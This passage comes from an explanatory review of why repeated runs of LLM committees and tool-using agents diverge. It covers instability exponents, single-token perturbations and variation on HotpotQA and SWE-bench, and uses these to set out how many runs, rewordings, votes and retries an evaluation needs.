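The repeated runs used identical prompts, but they ran on the providers' servers, where rounding can differ from call to call. When Shimao and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times, the text and preferences varied in about 40% to 50% of trials. New differences can therefore enter at each of a run's 100 agent calls, so the repeated runs are not twin runs.

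### Assigned roles and mixed models

Shimao and colleagues describe two ways to increase divergence: giving the agents different roles (Chair, Welfare, Rights, Equity and Security) and combining models from several companies. The table shows the results for the health care question. The last column converts each exponent into growth over the 17 rounds of the fit.

| Committee | Exponent per round | Growth of the distance |
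|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5-fold |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0-fold |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4-fold |

The two effects don't add up. If they did, the mixed committee with roles would have an exponent of 0.127.

The evidence that roles increase divergence is mixed. In committees that used a single model, roles raised the exponent for six of the 12 questions and lowered it for the other six, though some of the differences were tiny. The average exponent was 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without. The largest increase, from 0.0045 to 0.0838, was on a question about immigration. With roles, 9 of 20 committees departed from the most common decision on that question, while without roles all 20 made the same decision.

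The effect of mixing may partly come from which models are used. On the immigration question, committees without roles that used only Gemini 2.5 Flash had an exponent of 0.0693, compared with 0.0045 for GPT-4.1-mini. A committee that replaces some copies of GPT-4.1-mini with other models could diverge more even if mixing itself has no effect.

Removing the Chair's instructions reduced the exponent for all five questions tested, but the reduction was statistically clear for only two. On the immigration question, the exponent fell from 0.0838 to 0.0304, and all 20 committees reached the same decision. The median number of rounds they took to reach a majority rose from 2 to 16. The Chair had changed its preferred option an average of 2.8 times per run, while every other role averaged less than one change.

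Shortening the memory from 15 arguments to 3 reduced the exponent for all four questions tested. Each argument then directly reaches only three later calls, but the table of preferences still carries information between rounds. Shimao and colleagues didn't measure whether the more stable committees made better decisions.

### Growth without chaos

The exponent in this experiment can be positive even if small differences don't amplify themselves. If every round added an independent random shift to each committee's preferences, the distance between runs would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting an exponent to that curve from round 3 to round 20 gives 0.051, almost the same as the table's values for both committees with roles. If the distance grew at a constant rate, the exponent would be 0.102, higher than any value in the table.

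The preference scale also leaves little room for exponential growth. With three options, the mean distance among 20 runs can't exceed about 0.99, so a distance of 0.1 can grow at most tenfold. Shimao and colleagues tested the exponent by shuffling the rounds, which shows that the distance has a trend but not that the trend is exponential.

Other checks in the paper leave the same ambiguity. With roles, the exponent on the immigration question was almost the same at a temperature of 0.7 as at zero. Exponential growth could explain this, but so could a random walk, because multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the logarithm. Another test started 30 continuations from one committee state at a temperature of 0.7. Its measure subtracts the initial distance, which is zero, so any random variation makes the result positive.

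Shimao and colleagues ran six rewordings of the immigration question once each and measured an exponent of 0.030. They conclude that rewording is a smaller perturbation than server noise. But the reworded runs were subject to the same server noise, so the lower exponent can't mean that they were disturbed less. Four of the six runs chose one option and two chose another. If each run has a 45% chance of departing from the usual decision, as the runs with identical prompts suggest, at least two of six will depart from it 84% of the time without any rewording.

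"Chaos" is therefore too strong a word for these results. Shimao and colleagues call the exponent an "instability index" and don't claim that all committees are chaotic. The different decisions under identical prompts are better evidence of a practical problem than the exponent is.

Research suggests that committees also have stable tendencies in the conclusions they reach. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) fits a model in which each agent has an underlying belief, and finds that discussions settle within the range of these beliefs. A small input change could still affect where in that range a discussion settles. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that agents abruptly adopt a shared bias when their tendency to conform passes a threshold that depends on the noise in the debate. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment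 in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), interaction can magnify or reverse individual preferences, and the effect depends nonlinearly on the number of agents. Results for five agents may therefore not hold for 50.

### Changing one token in a committee

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, ruled out server noise by running Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding and checking that repeated runs matched exactly. They then added a vector to one hidden state near the end of the network and checked whether the next ten tokens changed.

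At positions with a small logit gap, the text changed in 52% of trials when the vector was as long as the hidden state. This fell to 20% for vectors 30% as long, and to about 4% for vectors at most 10% as long. The published average of 11.8% also includes trials with no perturbation. At positions with a large gap, the text never changed in the main experiment. These vectors are far larger than typical rounding errors, so the percentages don't show how often committees diverge in ordinary use.

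Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but preferences or decisions changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three. This is direct evidence that one altered token can change a committee's decision, though it often doesn't. The experiment didn't compare committees with single agents, so it doesn't show whether a committee amplifies the change more than one model would.

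### Repeated runs of one agent

An agent here is a model that runs in a loop and can call tools. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents 200 questions from HotpotQA and let them search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer. Four models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, making 8,000 runs in total. The average number of different action sequences in ten runs of a question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

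Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Mehta suggests that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run, since different queries return different documents. In a smaller test at temperature zero, five runs took an average of 2.3 different paths with Llama and 1.4 with GPT-5, while Claude and Gemini 3 Pro took the same path every time.

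Runs of programming agents also diverge early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was chosen. The standard deviation of the scores exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If the 500 problems vary independently, this implies that two runs have different outcomes on at least 22% of them, on average.

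An average can hide most of this variation. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of a GPT-4 agent each solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of an easier set of problems, but together they solved 32.7%. A second run solved only about two thirds of the problems the first had solved.

Different paths can also lead to the same result. Llama took at least four paths on 52% of Mehta's questions, yet its most common answer was correct on nearly three quarters of these. On 10% of all questions, Claude took at most two paths but usually gave a wrong answer. Taking the same action consistently is no better a sign of success. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four models on 50 SWE-bench tasks, with five runs per task. One model submitted a patch in 99% of its runs but solved the task in only 18%.

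### Tools that absorb a difference

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that tools can make differences harmless. Six models performed 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them, on a scale where 1 means identical.

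Tasks with more consistent tool sequences succeeded more often, 90.2% of the time compared with 61.2%. The consistency of the arguments passed to the tools had no clear relationship with success. For example, one run might look up "Alice" and another "alice", but the simulated address book ignores capitalization and returns the same contact. The tools made the results more alike, but the final answers still matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

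Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. This is less informative than it sounds, because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average.

Tests could likewise reduce differences between runs by rejecting wrong solutions until each run finds one that passes. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested an agent on tasks where a program checks its proofs. Guidance based on earlier failures raised the number of accepted attempts from 270 to 312 out of 372. Among tasks solved at least once in four attempts, the share of accepted attempts rose from 80% to 86%, so repeated attempts became somewhat more consistent. But the experiment compares success rates, so it can't show whether runs that diverged went on to reach the same solution.

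### How many runs an evaluation needs

Suppose a behaviour appears in 2% of slightly varied runs. The chance that 50 independent runs all miss it is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Reducing this chance to 5% takes 149 runs. If none of 50 runs shows the behaviour, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a true rate of up to 5.8%. Both figures assume independent runs. Fifty continuations from one saved state aren't independent, because they share all the choices made before that state, and neither are agents that exchange messages.

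The same problem can make a new agent look better than it is. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight attempts. Two modified versions solved seven of the 83. The paper doesn't count these as improvements, because an agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts.

Detecting small differences in average scores also requires repeated runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points per run, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each agent over the whole benchmark. This calculation treats the tasks as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would hold for other tasks. In Mehta's data, ranking the four models using one run per question gave the wrong order 29% of the time.

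### Repeats and rewordings

Repeating one prompt measures the variation caused by sampling and hardware, but not the effect of changing the prompt. A behaviour might occur in 2% of runs with every wording, or in every run with 2% of wordings. The table compares the chance of missing the behaviour in 50 runs for these two cases.

| How the 50 runs are divided | Every wording triggers it in 2% of runs | 2% of wordings always trigger it |
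|---|---|---|
| 50 wordings, once each | 36% | 36% |
| 10 wordings, five times each | 36% | 82% |
| One wording, 50 times | 36% | 98% |

Trying new wordings is therefore at least as useful for finding a rare behaviour as repeating the same prompt. Some repeats are still needed to separate the effect of the wording from chance, as the six reworded committee runs illustrate. If the system always gives the same output for the same prompt, repeating a prompt adds no information.

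The prompt wordings also have to represent real use. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) uses 24 programming tasks with 18 prompts each. Nine of the prompts for each task keep the objective, acceptance criteria and test command word for word, and vary only the surrounding instructions, for example by asking for deep thought or several approaches. This design separates changes in style from changes in the task.

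Even when the user's prompt stays the same, an agent may receive different text because its built-in instructions have changed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that updates often changed these instructions with no documented reason. The paper didn't measure the effects of the changes, but they make it risky to treat tests of two releases as repeats of one experiment.

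### Voting, retries and checkpoints

If runs differ only by chance, combining several should help. Mehta tested this by taking the most common answer from three runs and, separately, by accepting an answer only if all three agreed.

| Model | One run correct | Majority of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
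| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting helped little because the runs tended to get the same questions wrong. If each Llama run had an independent 73.6% chance of being correct on every question, a majority of three would be correct 82.8% of the time instead of the actual 75.6%. Requiring agreement helped three of the models much more, but it left 38% to 46% of their questions unanswered. Requiring agreement is useful when a person can handle those questions.

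Discussion among models isn't necessarily better than independent attempts. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), choosing the best of several separate answers had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for the best of three discussion methods. These figures measure quality rather than stability, and choosing the best answer requires a way to recognize it. Retries have the same limitation, since SWE-agent's success rate rises from 18% to 33% over six attempts only if something can identify a correct patch.

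Another approach is to monitor consistency during a run. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained a measure that estimates at each turn how far runs continued from that point will diverge from one another. Using it reduced the relative variation between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and improved final task progress in all eight.

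There is less evidence for checkpoints, which save a state so that an agent can return to it after a mistake. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, attributes large differences between three runs to early decisions and recommends checkpoints and retries, but doesn't test either. Because runs often diverge within the first few steps, a checkpoint saved later may already contain the mistake. Returning to a checkpoint also requires restoring files and databases along with the conversation, and it can't take back an email the agent has already sent.
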